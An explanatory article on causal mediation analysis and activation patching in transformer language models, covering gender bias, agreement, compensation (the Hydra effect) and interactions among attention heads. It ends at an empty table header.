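To draw the diagram, researchers have to list the properties that should determine the answer and the ways a model might go wrong. In the NLI study, this exposed the untested shortcut through the word relation. The diagram does not change the TCE or DCE, however. Researchers could calculate the same proportions without it by using the same edits in invariance and directional tests.

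A causal diagram is more useful when a researcher can edit the mediator. In the CV dataset, gender affects the quality label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. Changing the applicant's gender and letting education and experience change with it gives a total effect. Changing gender alone gives a direct effect. Under this diagram, a good classifier should respond to the first edit, because the label depends on education and experience, and ignore the second, because responding to gender alone would be biased.

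Researchers have no such choice with the gold label in the arithmetic and NLI diagrams. But a network might compute something that plays the same role, such as an estimate of the sum or of whether a context is downward. Researchers could set that estimate independently of the text, but only by editing the network's activations.

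## Interventions on neurons and attention heads

When the mediator is part of the network, researchers can measure direct and indirect effects just as Pearl defined them. Vig and colleagues did this for gender bias in 2020, and others soon applied the method to grammar and meaning. The models in those studies, mainly versions of GPT-2, are long out of date. Researchers still measure the same quantities in newer and larger models, usually under the name activation patching.

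### Layers, neurons and heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and represent each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates these lists in turn, and the model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the top layer's list for the last token. Vig and colleagues call each number in a list a neuron. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 768 neurons per token, and a "layer 0" below them that holds each token's representation before any processing.

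Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from those tokens in these proportions. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total.

Mueller and colleagues argue that no choice of mediator is ideal. Testing whole layers is quick, but a layer holds so much information that a large effect explains little. Neurons are more specific, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a large effect does not show what the neuron represents. Attention heads are few enough to test one by one, though most also have more than one function.

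### Four runs of "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 the text "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their outcome is the first probability divided by the second. The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man". To find out how much of the effect passes through one neuron at that word's position, a researcher needs four runs:

1. Run the "nurse" text, record the ratio and store the neuron's value.
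2. Run the "man" text and do the same.
3. Run the "man" text again with the neuron held at its "nurse" value, which gives the natural direct effect (NDE).
4. Run the "nurse" text again with the neuron moved to its "man" value, which gives the pure indirect effect.

In the first run, "he" had a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. In the second, the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6 (93.8 if the ratios are not rounded first). Vig and colleagues give no figures for the other two runs of this sentence, so the table uses invented figures for a neuron that doubles the ratio in either text.

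| Text | Neuron's value | "He" to "she" ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 0.14 | |
| Man | Man | 13.1 | Total: 92.6 |
| Man | Nurse | 6.55 (invented) | Natural direct: 45.8 |
| Nurse | Man | 0.28 (invented) | Pure indirect: 1 |

The direct and pure indirect effects add up to about half of the total effect. As in the film example, they add up exactly to the total on a logarithmic scale: 3.85 + 0.69 = 4.54.

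A higher total effect in this experiment may mean that a model is more biased about nurses or that it is more certain about men. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the first text, but it should still prefer "he" after "man". If its second ratio were also 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. Across the study's sentence templates, the ratio for "man" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4, so an unbiased model could have a total effect anywhere from 2 to 54.

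### How the output measure affects the average

Proportional changes can't fall below −1 but have no upper limit, so large increases outweigh equivalent decreases in the average. If the ratio rises a hundredfold for one prompt and falls a hundredfold for another, the effects are 99 and −0.99, and their average is about 49. The logarithms of the two factors, 100 and 1/100, would average zero. A few prompts with very small starting values can also dominate the average, as with the confidence measure for word problems.

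Vig and colleagues repeated their main analyses with three other measures. All three first rescale the probabilities of the two candidates to add up to 1. In the nurse example, this raises the probability of "he" from 0.12 to 0.93.

| Measure | Calculation | Nurse example |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised difference | Change in (probability of "he" minus probability of "she") | 1.62, out of a possible 2 |
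| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute changes in the two probabilities | 0.81, out of a possible 1 |
| Relative ℓ∞ distance | Logarithm of the larger proportional change, up or down | 2.52, with no maximum |

They found that their conclusions held under every measure. Larger models generally had larger effects, and the same broad patterns appeared inside the networks, though effects were less concentrated in absolute terms. The size of the differences depended on the measure. On one dataset, the total effect rose almost ninefold from the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest under the original measure, but less than fivefold under the normalised difference.

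The published total variation distances do not fit their definition. GPT-2 Small's ratio rose by an average of 25 per cent on that dataset, so the average distance should be at most about 0.06, but the reported value is 0.405. These distances are therefore poor evidence that the results would hold under a different measure.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

The nurse sentence is one of 2,873 prompts that Vig and colleagues used to study neurons. They made the prompts by putting 169 professions into 17 templates. To study attention heads, they adapted two existing datasets about pronouns, Winobias and Winogender. A typical prompt in these datasets is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as possible continuations. The first fits if "she" is the nurse, and the second if "she" is the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he".

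| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 Small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The version with random weights has the same structure as GPT-2 Small but is untrained. Its effect on the professions data is close to zero, so the large effects in that column must come from training. The control provides weaker evidence for the pronoun data because Vig and colleagues had removed every example with a negative total effect, along with the bottom quarter of the positive ones, so even random variation would give a positive average. Without this filter, DistilGPT-2's effect on Winobias falls from 0.118 to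 0.012, while GPT-2 XL's falls only from 1.049 to 0.660, so the increase with model size does not depend on the filter.

An appendix divides the professions by stereotype. For GPT-2 Small, the average effect is 129.36 for female professions and 15.16 for male ones, a difference Vig and colleagues attribute to a narrower view of women's work. But the two group labels may be swapped. The overall average is 112.28, so the group with the higher average must make up about 85 per cent of the examples, yet the study lists 130 male professions and only 29 female ones. For the other four trained models, the same calculation gives about 82 per cent, which matches the male share of the professions.

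Most of the indirect effect on Winobias passed through a few attention heads in the middle layers. Vig and colleagues built up a group of heads in GPT-2 Small by repeatedly adding the one that increased the joint indirect effect most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144. Many of the other 134 reduced the effect, partly offsetting the effect of the ten. One of the most influential heads, in layer 5, attended from the pronoun to the person whom the stereotype suggests.

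The effect was similarly concentrated among neurons. Changing about 4 per cent of them had the same effect as changing them all, and more than half of that 4 per cent were in layers 0 and 1. The layer-0 result is less informative than it looks, because setting every layer-0 neuron for "nurse" to its value for "man" is the same as changing the word.

Changing neurons one at a time gave very small effects, which added up to 4.0 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 112.3 when all the neurons changed together. Vig and colleagues describe the neurons as acting in synergy. Much of this gap could come from the ratio measure, since seven neurons that each doubled the ratio would have separate effects adding up to 7 and a joint effect of 127.

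For attention heads, the direct and pure indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. This happens when a head's pure and total indirect effects are equal. Vig and colleagues plotted one against the other for every head and example in Winobias, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78 per cent of the variation. Additivity held well on average and less well for individual examples. This is partly expected, because the effects on Winobias are small, and the effects of small changes to a smooth function nearly always add up. The professions data has far larger effects but provides no comparable test, because changing all the neurons there reproduces the whole total effect and leaves a direct effect of zero by definition.

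### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used the same method to study subject-verb agreement, which has right answers, whereas gender bias has no agreed correct size. They switched the subject between singular and plural, such as "athlete" and "athletes", and compared the probabilities of verb forms such as "confuses" and "confuse". They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some, the verb immediately followed its subject. In others, the two were separated by one or two adverbs, a prepositional phrase ("The mother behind the cars approves") or a relative clause ("The farmer that the parents love confuses").

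When subject and verb were adjacent, total effects ranged from 1,000 to 5,000, depending on the size of the model. Models with random weights had effects near zero. The numbers are less extreme than they look, because the formula multiplies two preferences together. If the correct verb form is G₁ times as probable as the wrong one after a singular subject, and G₂ times as probable after a plural one, then

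total effect = G₁ × G₂ − 1.

A model that favours the correct form by 32 to 1 after both singular and plural subjects already has a total effect of about 1,000. Because the total effect depends on the product of the two preferences, it can also be large when the model favours the wrong form in one case. A model that favours the correct form by 1,000 to 1 after plural subjects but the wrong form by 2 to 1 after singular ones still has a total effect of 499. Finlayson and colleagues therefore also reported the two preferences separately, and found that the preference for the correct form was always stronger after plural subjects.

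Larger models did not have consistently larger total effects, even though earlier research found that they choose the correct verb form more often. Adverbs between the subject and verb increased the effect, possibly because they signal that a verb is coming. Phrases containing another noun reduced it.

Finlayson and colleagues then measured the pure indirect effect of each neuron and examined the 5 per cent with the largest effects in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, effects kept rising towards the top layer when the verb immediately followed the subject. When one or more words separated them, effects peaked in layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They concluded that these two models use two different mechanisms for agreement. XLNet showed the second pattern for every structure, and they suggested that training on reordered sentences led it to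 learn a single mechanism.

If the edited neurons were at the subject's position, as they were at the profession's position in the gender study, a simpler explanation may be that all three results follow from where each model makes its prediction. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the top layer at the last position. When the verb comes next, the subject is in that position, so its top-layer neurons feed directly into the prediction. Once another word follows the subject, its top-layer neurons cannot affect the prediction, whatever mechanism the model uses. XLNet predicts a word from a placeholder at the new word's own position, so the subject is never in the position used for the prediction.

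The researchers also compared the sets of important neurons across structures and found that similar structures shared more of them. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, the pattern of overlap looked much like the similarities predicted from linguistic features. But this layer had the best match, and they had adjusted the weight of one feature to make the predicted similarities more intuitive, so the agreement is only suggestive.

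Finlayson and colleagues found no clear result for attention heads. The heads' indirect effects were positive about as often as negative and mostly added up to around zero. The researchers thought these effects might be noise.

### Distributivity and the total indirect effect

Ban and colleagues tested how models handle distributivity by replacing predicates that must apply to each person in a group, such as "smiled", with ones that may apply only to the group as a whole, such as "built a house". The total effect is the logarithm of the factor by which the new predicate multiplies the odds of "non-entailment".

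| Model | Average total effect | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 0.040 | 1.04 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.314 | 1.37 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 0.351 | 1.42 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.856 | 2.35 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge | 0.828 | 2.29 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.779 | 2.18 |

Every effect except the first was significantly above zero, which Ban and colleagues took as a sign that the models have some understanding of distributivity. The evidence is limited, because replacing "smiled" with "built a house" also changes the sentence's topic and length. Swapping one distributive predicate for another would show how much the odds change when the correct answer stays the same. Ban and colleagues also reported that larger models had larger effects, but with only six models, the correlation of 0.649 could easily have arisen by chance.

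To measure indirect effects, Ban and colleagues ran the sentence with the new predicate and reset neurons at every token at once to their values from the original sentence. This edit runs in the opposite direction from Vig and colleagues' and gives the total indirect effect, although both studies call their measure the natural indirect effect (NIE).

| | Vig and colleagues | Ban and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
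| Text in the edited run | Original | Changed |
| Neuron moved to | Its value for the changed text | Its value for the original text |
| Quantity | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect |
| Question answered | Can the neuron produce the effect by itself? | How much of the effect is lost without the neuron's change? |

The direct effect and the total indirect effect always sum to the total effect, so the fact that they do in the distributivity study is not evidence about the network. The additivity that Vig and colleagues reported was an empirical finding that might not have held.

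The definition also changes how to read the results. Ban and colleagues found that the most influential 1 per cent of neurons in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge and RoBERTa-large were "sufficient" to achieve the full total effect. Their experiment shows that the effect depends on those neurons, because returning them to their old values removes it. Testing whether the neurons could produce the effect by themselves in the original sentence would require measuring the pure indirect effect.

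On the ratio scale, the invented neuron in the nurse example has a pure indirect effect of 1 and a total indirect effect of 46.8. On the logarithmic scale that Ban and colleagues used, both effects are 0.69. The choice between the two definitions therefore matters most on the ratio scale, which Vig and colleagues used.

In all four models that Ban and colleagues examined, effects were largest in or near the middle layers. A single neuron in layer 0 of DeBERTa-v2-xlarge had an indirect effect of 0.67, more than three quarters of the model's total effect.

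### Activation patching in recent research

By 2026, the method was routine. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) treats causal mediation analysis and activation patching as two names for the same technique. The clean run uses a factual prompt such as "The capital of Italy is". A corrupted run adds random noise to the representation of the prompt's subject, which makes the right answer less probable. A third run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single component to its clean value. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer is the pure indirect effect, through that component, of changing the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Mueller and colleagues note that measuring direct effects has become less common in this research.

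Modica and colleagues applied the procedure to SpiritLM, a model that accepts both text and speech. Restoring components at the subject's tokens had strong effects with written prompts, but the effects were much weaker and more spread out with spoken versions. They concluded that the mechanisms for recalling facts carry over only partly to speech. A raw difference in probability cannot fully support this conclusion, because the effects would also be weaker if the model were initially less confident about spoken prompts or if the noise disrupted them less.

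Dividing by the total effect would help to separate these explanations. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1 70B. The model saw up to 48 descriptions paired with the words they describe, and then had to give the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The mediator was a subspace, a set of directions that each combine many neurons. After corrupting the new description, Xu and colleagues restored this subspace in one layer at a time. At best, this recovered 98 per cent of the lost log-probability, far more than restoring a random subspace of the same size.

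That figure is a pure indirect effect as a share of the total effect, so it does not mean that only 2 per cent of the effect takes other routes. Deleting the subspace from a normal run lowered the log-probability of the correct word by little more than 1 even in the most affected layers, leaving it with roughly a third of its original probability. Restoring the subspace nearly repaired the answer, but the model could often produce the correct answer without it.

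#### Questions, gaps and the word "any"

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, asked whether models handle related grammatical constructions with the same components. Their score combines both directions of patching. Finlayson and colleagues had suggested extending their own work to the two phenomena this study covers.

One is the filler-gap dependency. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. In "The man knows that the teacher liked", an object such as "her" still has to follow. The same dependency occurs in relative clauses, direct questions and sentences such as "It was the man that the boss scared". Kumon and Yanaka tested seven such constructions.

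The other phenomenon involves words such as "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context. A sentence can start with "No student has liked any" but not with "The student has liked any". Many of these contexts are downward monotone, like those in the sugar example, though questions also allow "any". The experiments used eight constructions of this kind and a control task in which the model had to match capitals with countries.

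For the pair of sentences about the teacher, let P(who) be the probability of a full stop after the "who" version, and P(that) its probability after the "that" version. Let P(who, old) be the probability when one component in the "who" run has its value from the "that" run, and P(that, new) the probability after the reverse replacement. The score for that component is

[log P(who) − log P(who, old)] + [log P(that, new) − log P(that)].

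Kumon and Yanaka write this as a single logarithm and do not describe it in terms of mediation. If changing "that" to "who" is the intervention, the first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the pure indirect effect. A component that carried the entire effect would therefore score twice the total effect. The score has the advantage of not depending on which sentence counts as the original, but a component with a large effect in only one direction can score the same as one with moderate effects in both.

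In Pythia 1B, a small model with 16 layers, the filler-gap constructions relied on largely the same components. Three attention heads stood out at the last word, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. The score for the last word's whole representation rose sharply at about the same depth. This suggests that early layers process the filler, such as "who", at its own position and that the heads then pass the information to the verb. The capitals task had a different pattern, so these heads do not simply connect any two distant words.

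Results for "any" and "ever" varied between constructions. With "no", information reached the last word in earlier layers, while conditionals and superlatives depended on different heads. Earlier research had suggested that a much smaller network of another type used monotonicity to decide where such words can occur. Kumon and Yanaka found no such mechanism shared across constructions in Pythia.

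They also tracked the filler-gap components through training. Embedded questions such as "knows who" are about 15 times as common in a standard English text collection as sentences such as "Who the dancer is listening to is". The scores for embedded questions were close to their final level after 4,000 training steps, but those for the rarer construction were still rising after 10,000. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had shared, localised mechanisms for filler-gap sentences.

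Two constructions that use the same heads may not use the same information, since one head can have several functions. Kumon and Yanaka did check that the results were not tied to particular words. The patching scores stayed consistent on sentences with an entirely different vocabulary, while scores from a method that requires training on examples fluctuated. Manipulating the components they identified also improved the models' accuracy on separate tests of whether sentences are grammatical, which would be unlikely if the patching scores were only an artefact of the original sentence pairs.

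## Compensation and interaction between components

When researchers patch one component and let the rest of the network run, later components can react to the change. If they compensate for it, a component that contributes heavily to an answer may seem to contribute nothing. Researchers can detect such cases in transformers because the architecture lets them calculate a component's direct contribution without patching anything.

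### The residual stream

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which is a running sum. Each layer reads the sum and adds two outputs to it, one from its attention heads and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. A layer can cancel part of the sum by adding its negative, but it never overwrites the sum. After the last layer, the sum therefore consists of the token's initial representation plus everything the layers have added.

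To predict the next token, the model divides the final sum by a measure of its size and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability. As long as the divisor stays the same, each logit is itself a sum, with one term for each attention output and one for each MLP output. A researcher can apply the same divisor and matrix to a single layer's output to calculate how much that layer adds to the logit of a token such as "baseball".

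Only outputs at the last token's position appear in this sum. Information at an earlier token has to pass through an attention head in a later layer to reach the last position, so it has no direct effect on the prediction.

### Direct and total effects of a layer

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used this property to compare direct and total effects inside a language model. In their definitions, the cause is a layer's output and not a change to the text. They replace that output with another value and measure how a logit changes:

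- The total effect is the change when all later layers respond to the replacement.
- The direct effect is the change when every other layer keeps its output from the normal run.
- The indirect effect is the change when the layer keeps its normal output and the other components take their replacement values.

The direct effect is a natural direct effect (NDE) with the later layers as mediators. Studies of activation patching usually report the total effect as an indirect effect, because the layer itself mediates the effect of the text.

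If the replacement is a list of zeros, the direct effect is the layer's term in the logit with its sign reversed. For other replacements, the direct effect also includes the new value's contribution to the logit, which McGrath and colleagues say is typically negligible.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of replacing a layer's output was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This was unexpected, because replacing the output removes the layer's own contribution and might also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, which have few components after them that could respond to the change.

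### How later layers compensate

A layer can have a large direct effect but almost no total effect. Suppose four sources contribute to the logit of the correct answer, and a researcher removes layer A's contribution.

| Source | Normal run | A removed, others held | A removed, others respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer B | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Later MLP C | −2 | −2 | −0.6 |
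| Everything else | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logit | 6 | 2 | 5.9 |

Removing A has a direct effect of −4 and a total effect of −0.1. The later layers restore the other 3.9, because B adds 2.5 more and C subtracts 1.4 less. Someone who looked only at the total effect would conclude that A hardly matters, although A contributes more to the logit than any other source in the normal run.

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. The outcome was the logit of the model's most probable next token minus the average logit of all tokens. They removed a layer's contribution by replacing its output with its output on another prompt from the collection, and did this with 15 different prompts because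 the effect of any single replacement was noisy.

In one example from McGrath and colleagues, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that late MLPs often lower the logit of the most probable token, which they call "erasure", and lower it less when an earlier layer has stopped raising it.

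To measure compensation across the whole dataset, they removed each layer in turn and added up the changes in the direct effects of all the layers after it. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, the later layers in the example above would restore 2.8 of the 4, leaving a total effect of −1.2.

Compensation tracked direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line fitted across prompts explained 92 per cent of the variation. But almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs erasing less, so the strongest case is poorly described as new heads taking over. Early layers had the opposite profile to layer A. Removing an early layer had a large total effect, because later layers depend on it, but almost no direct effect.

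Earlier researchers saw similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any single part. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute in other models. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favours networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

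The method also holds the divisor in the final normalization fixed, which leaves out one possible form of compensation. If removing a layer makes the running sum smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution to the logit grows even though no later layer has changed its output.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Compensation is one case of a broader problem with testing for causes by asking whether an output would change if a component changed. Aaron Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that this test can miss causes when more than one is sufficient for the outcome, and that the dependences it finds need not be transitive.

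To illustrate the first objection, suppose a film classifier has two internal units that both switch on for "superb", and either is enough to make it output "positive". Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, because the other is still on. A researcher who tests the units one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, even though switching off both flips the label. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

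The measured effect of each unit depends on the direction of patching. If both units are off because the review says "dull", switching on either one flips the label. Each unit then has a pure indirect effect of 1 and a total indirect effect of 0.

The second objection concerns chains of effects. A can affect B, and B can affect the output, even when A has almost no effect on the output. In the numerical example above, removing layer A changes what layer B adds, and changing what B adds would change the logit, yet removing A leaves the logit almost the same.

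A change to one component can also fail to affect the output when nothing compensates for it. Suppose one neuron has the value 2, a second neuron copies it, and the classifier outputs "positive" if the second exceeds 1. Raising the first neuron to 3 raises the second to 3 but doesn't change the label, even though setting the second to 0 would. A researcher who tests the links of a circuit separately and then joins them could therefore draw a path whose start has no effect on its end.

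### What patching one component leaves out

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, including Mueller, 2026) describes the problem of redundant causes in terms of mediation. It starts from the two directions of patching. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and restores one component to its value from the clean prompt, which gives the pure indirect effect. Noising runs the clean prompt and corrupts one component, which gives the total indirect effect and so includes the interaction. Noising is now the usual way to rank components, and the paper, like some of the epidemiological literature, calls the effect that noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE).

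The interaction is hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream carries information past each attention head and each MLP. A change to the text therefore reaches later layers both through a component and around it, and those layers combine the two resulting changes non-linearly.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it, and H the average curvature of the output, meaning how quickly the effect of one change varies as the other is made. Then

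interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B.

The film classifier's score is 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.3m + 0.3xm. Both changes are 1 and the curvature is 0.3 everywhere, so the interaction is 0.3. The same formula applies in a real network, where the two changes are vectors and H is a matrix.

The formula explains why Vig and colleagues found approximate additivity when their edit changed only a pronoun, since both δ_M and δ_B were small. It also gives a reason to doubt a common test of interpretability methods, which uses small transformers that the program Tracr has built to perform known calculations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models, so a method can pass this test and still fail on a trained language model.

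To see how much the interaction matters in trained models, they ranked attention heads by each of the two indirect effects and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.603 for gender bias and 0.513 for a task that requires choosing a later year. In GPT-2 XL, the correlation for the year task was only 0.10. These correlations cover all the heads, so they also reflect reorderings among heads that have little effect by either measure, which would not matter to a researcher looking for the few most important heads.

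### Name movers and their backups

The most detailed evidence comes from indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads perform this task, and sorted 26 of them into groups.

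Some of these heads detect that a name occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the other name to the output. Negative name movers push the output towards the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also found backup name movers, whose importance became clear only after the team disabled the name movers as a group.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both indirect effects for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt contained no repeated name, and the outcome was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. For one name mover, head 9 of layer 9 (numbering both from 0), the results were:

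- pure indirect effect: 2.575
- interaction: −2.281
- total indirect effect: 0.294

Restoring this head in the corrupted run therefore had almost nine times the effect of corrupting it in the clean run. It ranks 1st of the 144 heads on the pure effect but 12th on the total effect. Four backup heads that behave like name movers fall even further, from places 4 to 12 down to places 15 to 128.

Ranking by pure indirect effect would miss different heads. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by total indirect effect, but only one of them ranks that high by pure indirect effect. Restoring such a head in a prompt without a repeated name has little effect, because the head has nothing to detect and the heads that use its output lack the other information they need.

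These results depend on the corrupted prompt. If researchers only swap the two names, so that one name still occurs twice, the interaction mostly disappears and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.919. But four of the nine heads then drop out of the top 26 on the total effect as well. A small interaction may therefore mean only that the edit left most of the mechanism undisturbed.

#### Finding the backups

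A negative interaction is not enough to show that a head has a backup or is one. If two heads are redundant, each should matter more when the other is disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested for redundancy by disabling the name movers and measuring the other heads again. All four backup heads that behave like name movers had negative interactions, but disabling the name movers made almost no difference for three of them, so the low total effects of those three must have another explanation.

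Other backup heads did compensate. The total indirect effect of one head in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were disabled, although its own interaction was only −0.07. A head in layer 11 went from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. One of the negative name movers also switched from pushing towards the wrong name to helping slightly, which resembles the weaker erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in Chinchilla's MLPs. Testing heads only one at a time would not have revealed any of these changes.

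### Several mediators at once

Results for single components do not determine what happens when researchers patch several together. For two components, A and B, the joint effect is

effect of patching both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B,

where each effect is a total indirect effect. For the two redundant units in the film classifier, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. The cross-interaction is also the amount by which the effect of one component grows when the other has already been patched.

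The main theorem of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* extends this formula to any number of components. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects plus a cross-interaction for every group of two or more components. A set of k components has 2ᵏ − k − 1 such groups, so the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have about 67 million. Each separate effect also includes an interaction with the component's own bypass, which is distinct from the cross-interactions.

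In GPT-2 Small, these terms are large enough that the model did better with all 144 heads corrupted than with only the 26 heads of the circuit corrupted. Corrupting the circuit lowered the difference between the two names' logits by 4.75, while corrupting all the heads lowered it by 3.68. Corrupting all the heads lowered it less in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

The difference comes from the other 118 heads. Corrupting them lowered the outcome by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was corrupted. They help the model choose the right name when the circuit works and push it towards the wrong name otherwise. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which is larger in magnitude than the separate effect of the 118 heads.

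Cross-interactions can also show how heads depend on one another. They were negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect repetition, meaning that each head mattered less once the other was corrupted. One would expect this if S-inhibition heads need information from the heads that detect repetition.

### Searching for influential sets

Nobody can test every combination of heads in a large model, so recent methods search for combinations that have a large joint effect. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by patching pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small on the Winobias data. Some pairs had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and some had a smaller one. The effects of pairs of MLP layers were also not additive on the professions data.

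Yan and colleagues use the same kind of ratio as Vig and colleagues, so some of these departures could come from the measure itself, as with the neurons in the earlier study.

Yan and colleagues want to find the set of attention heads of a given size with the largest joint effect. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, and there are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 38 of them. They therefore assign each head a number between 0 (its normal value) and 1 (its value from the other prompt). They adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes in whichever direction improves the result. A penalty that grows during the search pushes each number to 0 or 1, with most ending at 0.

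The table compares this method with two older ones for GPT-2 Medium on the Winogender data. The joint effects are for sets of 10 per cent of the heads, but the 6 hours is how long the step-by-step search took to reach 40 per cent.

| Method | Joint effect | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the heads with the largest separate effects | 0.191 | 2.8 minutes |
| Add the best remaining head, one at a time | 0.208 | 6 hours |
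| Adjust all the dials together | 0.203 | 1.6 minutes |

Ignoring interactions reduced the joint effect by only about 8 per cent here, so the new method's main benefit over the step-by-step search was speed. The reduction was greater for Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model, on Winobias, where the heads with the largest separate effects had a joint effect of 0.279, compared with 0.752 for the set the new method found. On Winogender, however, ranking heads by their separate effects did better for the same model, with 0.450 against 0.366, so the new method can also settle on a poor set. The set with the largest joint effect also need not be the one the model normally relies on.

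### Holding the backups still

Another way to deal with compensation is to prevent it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, take this idea from a standard example in philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so whether the bottle breaks does not depend on her throw. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

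Researchers can do this in a network by patching one set of heads while pinning some later heads, called witnesses, to their values from the normal run. Pinning every later component would leave only the direct effect, and pinning none would give the usual activation patching result. For the name movers in GPT-2, the joint effect rose from 0.14 without witnesses to 1.16 with them. The backups' effect fell from 0.74 to 0.60, so the name movers ranked first when witnesses were used.

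Since researchers rarely know which heads to pin, the method averages over random choices. An algorithm called JuntaLearner searches for the important heads as follows:

1. Give every head the same score.
2. Draw several sets of heads at random, favouring heads with higher scores, and choose some later heads as witnesses.
3. Patch each set while holding its witnesses fixed, and measure how much worse the model does on the task.
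4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make the damage greater.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, then rank the heads by the gradients collected along the way.

The large sets at the start can reveal heads that matter only in combination, and the smaller ones help separate important heads from others that happened to be in the same set.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the algorithm on five tasks in each of GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Removal" in the table is the share of performance lost when the researchers patch the chosen heads, and "retention" is the share that remains when they patch all the others. "Specificity" is removal minus the average damage to other tasks. Each figure is an average over the 15 model-task pairs and over sets of heads of different sizes, with more weight on small sets.

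| Method | Removal | Retention | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
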